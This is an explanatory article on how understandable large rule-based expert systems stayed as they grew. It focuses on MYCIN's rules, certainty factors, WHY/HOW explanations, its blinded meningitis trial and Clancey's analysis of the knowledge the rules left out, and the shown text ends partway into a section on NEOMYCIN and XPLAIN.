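# How understandable large hand-built knowledge bases stayed as they grew: MYCIN, XCON, Cyc and others

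## Rules, inference and what it means to understand a knowledge base

An expert system is a computer program that applies written expertise to problems people would normally take to a specialist, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking that a computer order includes every part it needs. Researchers built the first ones in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s companies were selling tools for making them. The expertise is written as statements in a stylised language that a person can read. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised on infections, contained hundreds of these statements. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, grew to thousands, and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, grew to millions. The question for all of them is whether people could still understand and safely change the collection once it had grown.

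The knowledge base is the store of rules and facts. Its designers keep it separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them to a case. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained the reason for this separation with payroll software. An ordinary payroll program contains a good deal of knowledge about taxes, but its programmers have coded that knowledge for a single use, and they would have to recode it to get tax advice from it. With a separate knowledge base, the same statements could also be used to work out, for example, how much two more deductions would save. The engine can be tiny. Johnson, in *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, a market report from the mid-1980s, wrote that the core of a simple one takes a few lines of code, while the knowledge base has virtually no limit on its size.

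Most of the systems discussed below store their knowledge as rules. A rule is an if-then statement. When its conditions hold, the engine draws its conclusion or takes its action. (Cyc stores assertions, which are statements in logic and may be single facts or general rules.) The working memory holds what the engine currently takes to be true about the case. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, an essay first published in 1977, called this arrangement a production system and thought its most fundamental feature was that rules never call one another. One rule can affect another only by changing the working memory, which every rule can read.

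### Three rules for a parcel depot

Suppose a depot uses these rules to decide how parcels travel.

- **Rule 1.** If the parcel contains a lithium battery, then the parcel is hazardous.
- **Rule 2.** If the parcel is hazardous, then it goes by road.
- **Rule 3.** If the parcel is urgent, then it goes by air.

A parcel arrives that contains a lithium battery, is urgent, and has 600 kilometres to go. Those three facts enter the working memory. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known facts and applies rules whose conditions those facts meet, one per cycle. Here two rules qualify at once, so the engine has to choose between them, which is called conflict resolution. Davis and King listed several policies in use: ranking all the rules in a fixed order, preferring the most specific rule, and preferring rules that match the most recently changed facts. The depot's engine picks the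 rule with the most conditions and, in a tie, the one listed first. It never applies a rule twice to the same parcel, and it stops when the parcel has a route.

| Cycle | Rules whose conditions hold | Rule applied | Added to working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | Rule 1 | The parcel is hazardous |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | Rule 2 | The parcel goes by road |

The trace records which rules the engine applied, and in what order, to reach its conclusion. In this case the engine applied Rule 1 and then Rule 2, so two sentences are enough to explain to a clerk why the parcel is on a lorry.

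Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it, then for facts that satisfy those rules. Take the question whether the parcel goes by road, and let the working memory start out empty:

1. Rule 2 could conclude that the parcel goes by road. It needs to know whether the parcel is hazardous.
2. Rule 1 could conclude that the parcel is hazardous. It needs to know whether the parcel contains a lithium battery.
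3. No rule concludes anything about batteries, so the engine asks the clerk, who answers yes.
4. Rule 1 now gives "hazardous", and Rule 2 gives "by road".

The trace again shows Rule 1 followed by Rule 2, but the engine never checked whether the parcel was urgent. Johnson advised chaining backward when the possible conclusions are known in advance, as in medical diagnosis, and forward when they are not, as in configuring a computer. He added that most real applications need both. MYCIN mainly chained backward, which Davis and King judged easier to follow because it resembles part of how people reason.

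### How people wrote the rules

Knowledge engineers turned what experts knew into rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the work as acquiring the knowledge, representing it, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Acquiring the knowledge was the slow part. MYCIN's builders recalled in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that it was useless to ask their physicians to tell them everything they knew, since the physicians were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The builders succeeded by discussing particular difficult patients and pressing the experts to justify each question and decision. These conversations produced single inferences, each small enough to write as one rule. The experts then watched the program chain their rules together on a case and objected where the result looked wrong.

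Even so, it could be hard to find the rule behind a wrong decision. According to the course notes *Advanced Information Systems*, this difficulty led to TEIRESIAS, a companion program that explained MYCIN's decisions and helped a clinician amend the rules that had produced a wrong one. The cycle of questioning, writing, showing and correcting took a lot of labour. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) says that collaborations between experts and knowledge engineers could last years or even decades.

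### What the builders claimed

Three claims recur in the writing of the 1970s and 1980s. One is that a builder can add rules one at a time. Davis and King argued that since no rule is ever called directly, a builder can add or delete one without editing any other. In a conventional program, a new procedure does nothing until a programmer makes some other part call it, and removing a procedure at random will generally cripple the program. They suggested that many production systems would still behave more or less reasonably after some of their rules were removed. Brachman and Levesque's teaching slides (2005) still listed the independence of rules, but under the heading "claimed advantages".

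Builders also claimed that experts could read the rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* states that the physicians could examine and critique them "without difficulty" and could find the sources of poor performance fairly easily. This is the team's own account, and the physicians were collaborators who had supplied the rules. Johnson told prospective buyers that even non-specialists could understand a knowledge base's contents and monitor its correctness.

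Davis and King held that the system should be able to explain a step simply by stating the rule behind it, as long as the rule contains all of its own context. They conceded that some of MYCIN's rules did not. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that explanation matters in practice because both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself.

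These claims reflected early design goals. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* records that MYCIN's designers set out to use a simple, uniform format that would be easy to modify, and that they considered reasonable explanations as important to the system's acceptance as good advice. But the experience behind the claims was mostly with small systems. Johnson counted more than 180 experimental projects and demonstrations in the United States and Britain. Perhaps 20 had reached routine use, and almost all of those had taken six person-months or less to build.

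### Reading, tracing and predicting

Legibility is how far a person can read an entry, trace a conclusion and predict the effect of a change. Those are separate abilities, and each of the later cases faces a question about each of them:

- Can a person read one entry and say what it means?
- Can a person trace one conclusion back to the entries that produced it?
- Can a person predict what a change to the knowledge base will do?

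The depot's rules are easy to read and trace. Suppose the manager thinks too many parcels are flying and makes Rule 3 stricter: *if the parcel is urgent and has more than 500 kilometres to go, then it goes by air.* The manager expects fewer parcels to go by plane and nothing else to change, except that urgent, harmless parcels for nearby towns may need a new rule to give them a route.

When the engine runs forward on the same parcel again, Rules 1 and 3 both qualify in the first cycle, as before, but Rule 3 now has two conditions and Rule 1 has only one. The engine picks the more specific rule, sends the parcel by air, and stops without inferring that the parcel is hazardous. Tightening the rule for air shipping has therefore put a lithium battery on a plane. Every rule is still readable, and the trace, now one line long, is even easier to follow than it was.

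The hazard rules' precedence over Rule 3 came from a tie in the number of conditions and from the order of the list, and was not written in any of the rules. Davis and King called this kind of dependence implicit context, where a rule low in the list may be meant to apply only when the conditions of the rules above it have failed, but this is not written in the rule. Running the edited rules backward to determine whether the parcel goes by road still gives the answer yes, so the same three rules give different answers depending on the engine.

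Rule order also affected working programs. Davis and King reprinted five rules by Donald Waterman that add two single-digit numbers, and pointed out that the system would not add at all if the fifth rule came before the first. They also described Allen Newell's simulations of human memory, some of which behaved very differently even though they differed only in the order of two rules. They concluded that reading a production system tends to reveal more about what knowledge it may contain than about how it works, because the reader has to keep the entire working memory in mind and scan the entire rule set at every cycle.

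A patient reader can work out how three rules interact, since only three pairs might compete. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs. Most of these pairs will never apply to the same case, but the text of the rules doesn't show which ones will.

How much the order of rules matters depends on the engine and the task. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) describes a class of problems in which order makes no difference. In these problems, the data and knowledge are reliable and do not change with time, there are few possible solutions, and the system only adds conclusions and never has to withdraw one. Stefik and colleagues observed that most real tasks do not meet these requirements. MYCIN tried all the rules relevant to a question instead of stopping at the first success, so the order of its rules usually did not matter. Davis and King thought that a builder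 of such a system could simply add a new rule. They expected the effects of a change to be harder to predict and control in systems that scan conditions and use a complex conflict-resolution policy.

Davis and King noted that, because rules have such a restricted format, a program can search them for pairs that draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions, or for one rule that makes another redundant. Such a search would miss the clash between the depot's Rules 2 and 3, because their conditions differ. To find it, the program would also need the information that a parcel can be both urgent and hazardous, and that it cannot travel by both road and air. Davis and King treated checks like this as a separate class that requires extensive knowledge of the domain.

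### Brittleness and maintainability

Brittleness is failure, often without warning, on cases the builders did not foresee. Suppose an urgent parcel with 600 kilometres to go contains a tin of paint thinner. No rule mentions paint thinner, so the parcel goes by air, and the trace looks exactly like the trace for a box of books. Legibility gives little protection here, because even someone who reads all three rules carefully will notice the missing one only by thinking of paint thinner independently. Bobrow and colleagues made the general point that the knowledge in systems such as MYCIN is explicit but often does not specify its own limitations. Legibility helps much more after a failure, because a person can follow the trace directly to the gap in the rules.

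Dhar wrote that expert systems "became brittle at scale" and often made errors of common sense. This is a historian's summary without measurements, and it doesn't establish whether size caused the brittleness or only exposed it more often. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, thought the systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and he set out to supply it.

Maintainability is how much work it takes to correct or extend a system without breaking what already works. Builders could not avoid this work because, as Bobrow and colleagues put it, expert systems must be extended and changed over time. Reading the rules and tracing the inferences help a maintainer find a fault, but the work needed to repair it depends on how well the maintainer can predict the effects of a change.

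After learning about the battery, the depot's manager might add a condition to Rule 3: *and nothing in the working memory marks the parcel as hazardous.* This would not change the result, although it looks right. In the first cycle, the engine has not yet applied Rule 1, so the parcel is not marked as hazardous and the new condition is met. The engine again chooses Rule 3, which now has three conditions.

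The manager could fix this by copying the battery test into Rule 3, but every new hazard would then have to be added in two places. Alternatively, Rule 3 could wait for a marker meaning "hazard check finished", which another rule would have to place in the working memory at the right moment. Builders of real systems often used such markers, but Davis and King took heavy use of them to coordinate particular rules as a sign that the method suited the task badly. They quoted Thomas Moran, who had used such markers in a rule-based model of human thinking and found the program very delicate and very hard to change: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

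## MYCIN: how the program answered why and how

MYCIN mostly avoided the rule-ordering problem that put a lithium battery on a plane, because it tried every relevant rule. A Stanford team built it in the 1970s for physicians, who often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete and uncertain evidence. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* divides the task into four decisions: which organisms, if any, are causing significant disease, what they are likely to be, which drugs might work against them, and which of those drugs to give. The first version covered bloodstream infections, and the team later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

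MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Most of the detail about them comes from the program's builders, whose papers Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. The rule counts understate the size of the knowledge base, because MYCIN also kept facts in lists and tables. One table held the shape, oxygen requirement and Gram stain (a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups) of every genus in the system. A single rule that used this table replaced a separate rule for each genus. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, the program had the names of 120 organisms, but rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence. It reached the rest through tables or the patient's earlier cultures.

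### One rule in two forms

Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, printed RULE036 both as the computer stored it and as a physician would see it.

| Stored form | MYCIN's English |
|---|---|
| `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD)` | The morphology of the organism is rod |
| `(SAME CNTXT AIR ANAEROBIC)` | The aerobicity of the organism is anaerobic |
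| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY BACTEROIDES TALLY .6)` | There is suggestive evidence (.6) that the identity of the organism is bacteroides |

The first three lines are the rule's conditions, and the fourth is its conclusion. `CNTXT` stands for whichever organism the engine is applying the rule to. `TALLY` stands for how certain the conditions are in that case, and 0.6 is the strength the expert gave the rule.

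The left-hand column is LISP code, which the engine runs to apply the rule. The program generates the right-hand column by filling blanks in sentence patterns. Each function, such as `SAME`, has a pattern, and each clinical attribute has a phrase that fills a blank. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of their 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues put the number of such building blocks at 60. A builder who made a new rule from these pieces did not have to write a description of it.

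The sentence the physician reads and the code the engine runs therefore come from the same stored rule, so an edit changes both. In Shortliffe's account, the conditions of RULE037 include that the organism is aerobic and that its identity is still uncertain. In a consultation printed by Scott and colleagues, the rule with that number requires a different oxygen type and an infection caught outside hospital. Whoever changed the rule did not have to rewrite its explanation separately.

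MYCIN's English translations of its rules could be awkward. One of the experts had offered a rule about the place where an organism entered the body. If the bacteria that normally live there are known to the program, the organism is probably one of them, unless its stain, shape or oxygen requirement rules this out. Shortliffe called the translation of this rule "somewhat stilted". It included the phrase "the members you are considering" and ended in a string of attribute codes.

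### A consultation

A consultation is an attempt to apply one rule, RULE092, to one patient. The rule has two conditions. Some organism must require treatment, and the program must have considered organisms that no culture has yet revealed. If both hold, the program lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. Otherwise it reports that the patient needs no treatment. Everything else happens because the engine has to find out whether those conditions are true:

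1. Two rules could establish that an organism requires treatment. The engine starts with RULE090, under which organisms associated with significant disease require it.
2. RULE090 applies to organisms, and at this point the program has none on record. It asks the physician what the laboratory has grown from the patient's cultures.
3. For each organism, the engine now needs to establish whether the associated disease is significant. Five rules bear on this, and under one of them, RULE038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
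4. No rule can work out which part of the body a culture came from, so the program asks.

When MYCIN needs a laboratory result, it asks the physician first and uses its rules only if the physician doesn't have it. For a clinical judgment, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries its rules first and asks the physician only if the rules fail. If the physician can't answer, it drops the rule that needed the information and continues with the others.

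The engine tried rules in an arbitrary order, so it also asked questions in an arbitrary order. Shortliffe found that physicians were annoyed when the program did not begin with the basic questions. The team then made the program ask a fixed set of basic questions as soon as a new culture or organism came up.

Van Melle's sample patient was a 55-year-old man with an unidentified organism in his blood. The physician reported a gram-negative rod and suspected that it had entered through the gut. After some fifty questions, the program named four bacteria that it might be, including *E. coli*. It recommended a single drug, gentamicin, to cover all four, calculated the dose from the patient's weight, and warned that the dose should change if his kidneys failed. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, about a patient with meningitis, shows the second condition of RULE092 in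 use. The program announces that it is considering organisms not found in the cultures, then asks about persistent headache and signs such as a stiff neck.

### Certainty factors

A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that MYCIN attaches to a statement about the patient. A value of 1 means definitely true, −1 means definitely false, and 0 means either no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Van Melle described these numbers as informally based on probability theory but not themselves probabilities, and this informal basis later drew criticism.

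Physicians could qualify their answers in the same way by adding a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe wrote that using whole numbers also discouraged physicians from comparing them with probabilities.

Rules carry certainty factors too, and the engine combines these with the certainties of the rules' conditions. In Shortliffe's example, a rule of strength 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The engine takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the conditions together and multiplies it by the rule's strength, giving the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A condition of this type counts as met only if its certainty is above 0.2, a cut-off the team chose by trial.

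Often several rules support the same conclusion. If the conclusion already has a positive certainty X and another rule supports it with a positive certainty Y, the new certainty Z is

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose one rule supports streptococcus at 0.4 and a second supports it at 0.6. The combined certainty is then Z = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76. The first rule leaves the certainty 0.6 short of 1, and the second closes 60 per cent of that gap. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, which is also 0.76. Further support brings the figure closer to 1 but never past it. When some of the evidence is negative, the engine uses a modified formula.

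For a few rules, order can matter. One expert said that he would ask about the skin sores typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected that organism. The resulting rule, RULE040, tests whether the organism may be *Pseudomonas* and then strengthens the same conclusion. The engine holds such rules back until it has tried all the ordinary ones. Shortliffe acknowledged that when more than one of the held-back rules succeeded, their order could still change the final figure.

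When MYCIN translated a rule into English, it also put the rule's strength into words. It printed "strongly suggestive evidence" for a strength of 0.8 or more, "suggestive evidence" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive evidence" below 0.4, each followed by the number in brackets.

### WHY and HOW

*Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) distinguished two questions that a physician could ask MYCIN. The program explained why it had asked for a piece of information by naming the rules that could use it, and how it had reached a conclusion by naming the rules that had led there.

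Both answers come from a record called the history tree, which the engine builds as it works. Each point in the tree is a goal, meaning something that the engine has tried to find out. With the goal, the program stores whether it asked the physician or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule needs a fact that the program does not yet have, finding that fact becomes a new goal underneath. In the consultation printed by Scott and colleagues, one branch of the tree looks like this:

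- Goal: the identity of the organism. RULE003 could help, but it needs the organism's category.
  - Goal: the category of the organism. RULE037 could help, but it needs to know where the patient caught the infection.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule applies, so the program asks the physician (question 15).

The physician types WHY instead of answering question 15. The program restates the question in full, to show how it has interpreted the word, and then moves up one level. Its reply is that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, so if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, RULE037 gives strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moves up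 another level, and the program prints RULE003 to show that the category is needed to work out the organism's identity. In one of van Melle's examples, three WHYs lead from a question about an enzyme added to a blood culture to the question of which organisms need treatment.

HOW goes down the tree. Every statement in a reply has a number, and the physician can type HOW followed by that number. The program cites RULE027 when asked how it established the organism's oxygen type. For the Gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied this in answer to question 11. HOW also works for goals the engine has not yet reached, by looking up the rules the program would use.

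### The question answerer

A physician could ask WHY and HOW during a consultation. For other questions, MYCIN had a separate program that accepted simple English. It reduced each word to a standard form using a dictionary of about 1,400 words, compared the result with about 50 sentence patterns to classify the question, and passed it to a routine written for that type. Scott and colleagues called these techniques crude and thought they worked because the vocabulary of infectious disease is so specific.

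Some questions concerned the rule base itself. For every clinical attribute, MYCIN kept one list of the rules that tested it and another of the rules that drew conclusions about it. When a user asked how MYCIN would use information about a urinary tract procedure to identify an organism, it compared these lists and found three rules. The user chose to see RULE156, which gives suggestive evidence for *E. coli* when a gram-negative rod in the blood has entered through the urine, the patient has had no such procedure, and nobody has treated the patient for a bladder infection.

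These lists are also the closest MYCIN comes to helping someone predict the effect of a change. A builder who wants to alter how the program infers an attribute can print every rule that tests it. The list shows which rules the change might affect, but the builder still has to run cases to find out what happens to the advice.

To answer questions about a particular patient, the routine also reads the history tree. For example, when a user asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus, the routine first found the only rule that could have concluded streptococcus, RULE033, and then looked up what had happened to it. The engine had never tried the rule because it requires a round organism and the program had already recorded this one as a rod.

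MYCIN's answers could be true without giving the user the full reason. One user asked whether the program had found out about the patient's blood count. It answered that it had never needed to, since only RULE109 would have used the result. Asked about RULE109, it answered that the rule helps determine whether an organism is a contaminant, which it had not needed to determine. When the user asked why not, it listed six rules that might have used that information, none of which had succeeded. The user picked one of the six and learned which condition had failed.

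### What makes the explanations faithful

MYCIN's explanations report rules that the engine actually applied or rejected. The engine records them as it reasons, and the text of each rule comes from the code that the engine ran. MYCIN does not take a finished conclusion and compose a plausible argument for it, as another program could, perhaps without its users noticing.

The guarantee is weaker for questions about the engine. Programmers wrote what they knew of the engine into each question-answering routine by hand, including when it tries a rule and what makes a rule fail. Scott and colleagues did not have the explanation program read the engine's code. If somebody had changed the engine and forgotten to update a routine, that routine's explanations could have been wrong even though no rule had changed.

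Wallis and Shortliffe judged the answers accurate but limited to part of the reasoning. Most explanations covered a single rule, and a physician who wanted the whole argument had to ask to see every rule involved. Typing a number after WHY set the level of detail and could combine several rules in one answer, but users seldom did this. The rules also left out much of the medical reasoning behind them, so a record of which rules were used could not supply it.

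### The blinded trial of its advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose the cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The team ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they liked. With MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatments the hospital had actually given, this made ten sets of prescriptions.

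Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Yu and colleagues counted a prescription as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five evaluators, out of 10 |
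|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism, and neither did three of the specialists or the hospital's physicians. The physicians used more drugs, however. They gave two or three in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

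The specialists' scores of around 60 per cent reflect how little the evaluators agreed with one another. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone. Four evaluators had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's prescription.

The trial supports the claim that MYCIN advised about as well as specialists on this one task. It does not show that MYCIN was better than the best of them, since only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the top faculty member. The reported statistical test (F = 3.29, p < 0.01) rejects only the idea that all ten prescribers were equally good. Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the program, named the small number of cases as the main limitation. The evaluators saw prescriptions in a standard format without reasons, so their ratings do not measure the quality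 of MYCIN's explanations.

### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians what a program that gives medical advice should be able to do. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were faculty members and local physicians affiliated with Stanford, 41 per cent of the 149 approached. The respondents rated 15 statements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

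The physicians gave their highest average rating, 1.42, to the statement that such programs should be able to explain their decisions. They gave the next highest, 1.14, to being portable and available at any time and place. They did not insist on perfection, giving −0.25 to the demand that a program never make an error in planning treatment and −0.45 to the demand that it never make a wrong diagnosis.

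Physicians who expect errors have good reason to want explanations, which give them a chance to catch the errors. But the survey measured opinions about programs that few respondents are likely to have used. More than half of the respondents had chosen to take a course on the subject, and one of the two people who conducted the survey had helped build MYCIN.

### Why MYCIN stayed out of the wards

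*Major Lessons from This Work* records that the builders originally intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards. They never did, and they retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, even though studies had shown that the program's decisions were excellent. They attributed this to what they had learned about putting such a program into clinical use. Some practical obstacles are clear from the program itself. A physician had to sit at a terminal and type answers to about fifty questions. The program could handle only blood infections, meningitis and bladder infections, so it could not suggest a treatment for pneumonia. When the group later built ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, it set out to remove the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic and gave much more attention to how physicians would use the new program.

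The clarity of MYCIN's reasoning seems to have played little part in the decision. The closing chapter describes the program's explanations as generally easy for people seeking advice to understand, so the builders did not think they had failed on this point. But clear explanations did not reduce the typing or broaden the narrow coverage, and without a ward test, nobody found out whether they would have persuaded physicians to use the program. The survey came too late to guide the decision and might not have helped, since the physicians who rated explanation at 1.42 gave only 0.35 to the statement that a program should take little effort to learn or use.

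## MYCIN: what the explanations left out and why the rules were hard to change

Nobody tested MYCIN's explanations on a hospital ward, but William Clancey, who had helped write the explanation program, tried to teach with them. He built GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He expected this to be straightforward because experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already explain how it used them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reported his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student. GUIDON could not justify MYCIN's rules or fully describe its approach to a case, because the people who wrote the rules had recorded neither the justifications nor the approach.

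In one of his example consultations, the program asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times and gets three rules. Under the first, a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. Under the second, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. Under the third, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

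A student would probably ask next why steroids point to those bacteria, and MYCIN could not answer. The WHY command always meant "how is this information useful?", and Randall Davis, who developed it, had already pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay about a single rule: if the patient is less than eight years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalled that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

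The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this and didn't need it in ordinary cases, because the steps from the drug to the teeth are the same for every child. But a physician who knows that the rule protects a child's appearance can decide to break it when the infection might kill the child, while MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

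When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. So Clancey did not think the experts had held anything back. It was also unclear how much a justification should include. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds, which few students need. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already have, for example that nobody wants black teeth.

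An explanation can satisfy people in this way without being true. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. By 1983 biologists had discredited this account, though Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

The numbers in the rules, called certainty factors, also needed explaining. Clancey found that in rules about causes, they generally combined how strongly the evidence pointed to a diagnosis with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. MYCIN presents the 0.4 in the steroids rule simply as evidence for *E. coli*, so a reader can't tell how much of it reflects the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated.

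### Strategy hidden in the order of conditions

RULE535, which Clancey called the alcoholic rule, has five conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis that needs treatment.
2. The program has nothing but circumstantial evidence to go on.
3. Bacteria are causing the meningitis.
4. The patient is more than 17 years old.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

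The engine checks the conditions from the top, so their order determines what it asks first, even though it makes no logical difference. Condition 4 stops the program from asking whether a child drinks. If someone swapped conditions 4 and 5, the program could ask about the drinking habits of a two-year-old. The rule doesn't state the reason for this order, which is that children are very rarely alcoholics.

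Conditions 1 and 3 contain part of a diagnostic plan. MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis before it determines whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then considers particular bacteria. To find the whole plan, Clancey had to analyse the entire rule set and list the program's goals in the order the engine settled them. MYCIN first determines whether there is an infection and what kind, then whether any cultures are contaminated, then which organisms have grown, and finally which other bacteria the treatment should cover. Teachers of medicine explain plans like this to their students, but MYCIN could not explain the one it followed, because its answers to WHY gave no reason for the order of conditions within a rule.

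In other places the order had no purpose. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. In one consultation it asked in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, two other illnesses, removal of the spleen, and burns. Asking about surgery before neurosurgery was deliberate, for the same reason as asking about age before alcohol, but most of the rest of the order reflected only the numbering of the rules. A student watching the program to learn diagnosis could not tell which parts of the order were deliberate.

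### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. The table applies his division to the steroids rule.

| Kind | What it covers | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Which hypotheses and questions to take up, and in what order | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | The categories and relations that connect a plan to particular rules | Taking steroids is one way of becoming a compromised host, and gram-negative rods are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis |
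| Support | Why the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

The rule writers had built some of the strategy and structure into the rules' conditions, where the program could use it but not describe it. The support was missing altogether, as were many of the relations that a student would learn in the first week. Clancey noted, for example, that MYCIN's knowledge base did not explicitly include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

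To show what better explanations would need, he wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholic patients, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

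Clancey argued against rewriting the rules so that MYCIN reasoned through these steps itself. Physicians often can't observe the steps directly, and usually infer how an organism got into the body after they have made the diagnosis. Experts go straight from the evidence to the likely organisms, and use the causal account when something looks odd or when they want to check that everything fits. Students need the causal account to understand the rules, but they would be slow at ordinary cases if they always reasoned through it. One set of rules therefore could not easily serve both efficient diagnosis and teaching.

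### Changing the rules

An earlier report of the same analysis, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, states that people other than the original rule authors found the rule set difficult to modify. The physicians who had found the rules easy to criticise had supplied those rules themselves, so they knew what each condition was for.

Clancey described his own team's experience of the difficulty but did not measure it, for example by timing newcomers or counting their mistakes. When the team reorganised MYCIN's rules for a new program, they spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual rules and conditions were for, even though Clancey had by then worked with MYCIN for several years.

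RULE500 divides the level of protein in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives certainty factors in each range for or against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The expert behind the rule had a simple principle in mind. He thinks of viral infections when the level is below 40 and of the other three when it is above 100. The rule does not state this principle, so a newcomer who wants to correct one figure cannot easily judge whether the neighbouring figures should change too.

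Terms also changed meaning as the rule base grew. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and cultures free of contamination. This did not hurt MYCIN's performance, because a vague term works well enough as long as the rules that use it produce the right advice. But Clancey found vague rules difficult to understand and modify. He concluded that a rule base, like any other program, needs extensive documentation and a well-structured design.

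### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

MYCIN had a few rules about the order in which to try other rules. For pelvic abscesses, one of these had the engine try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. The principle behind it is to consider common causes first. Clancey objected that writing a separate rule like this for each disease would repeat the principle many times without ever stating it.

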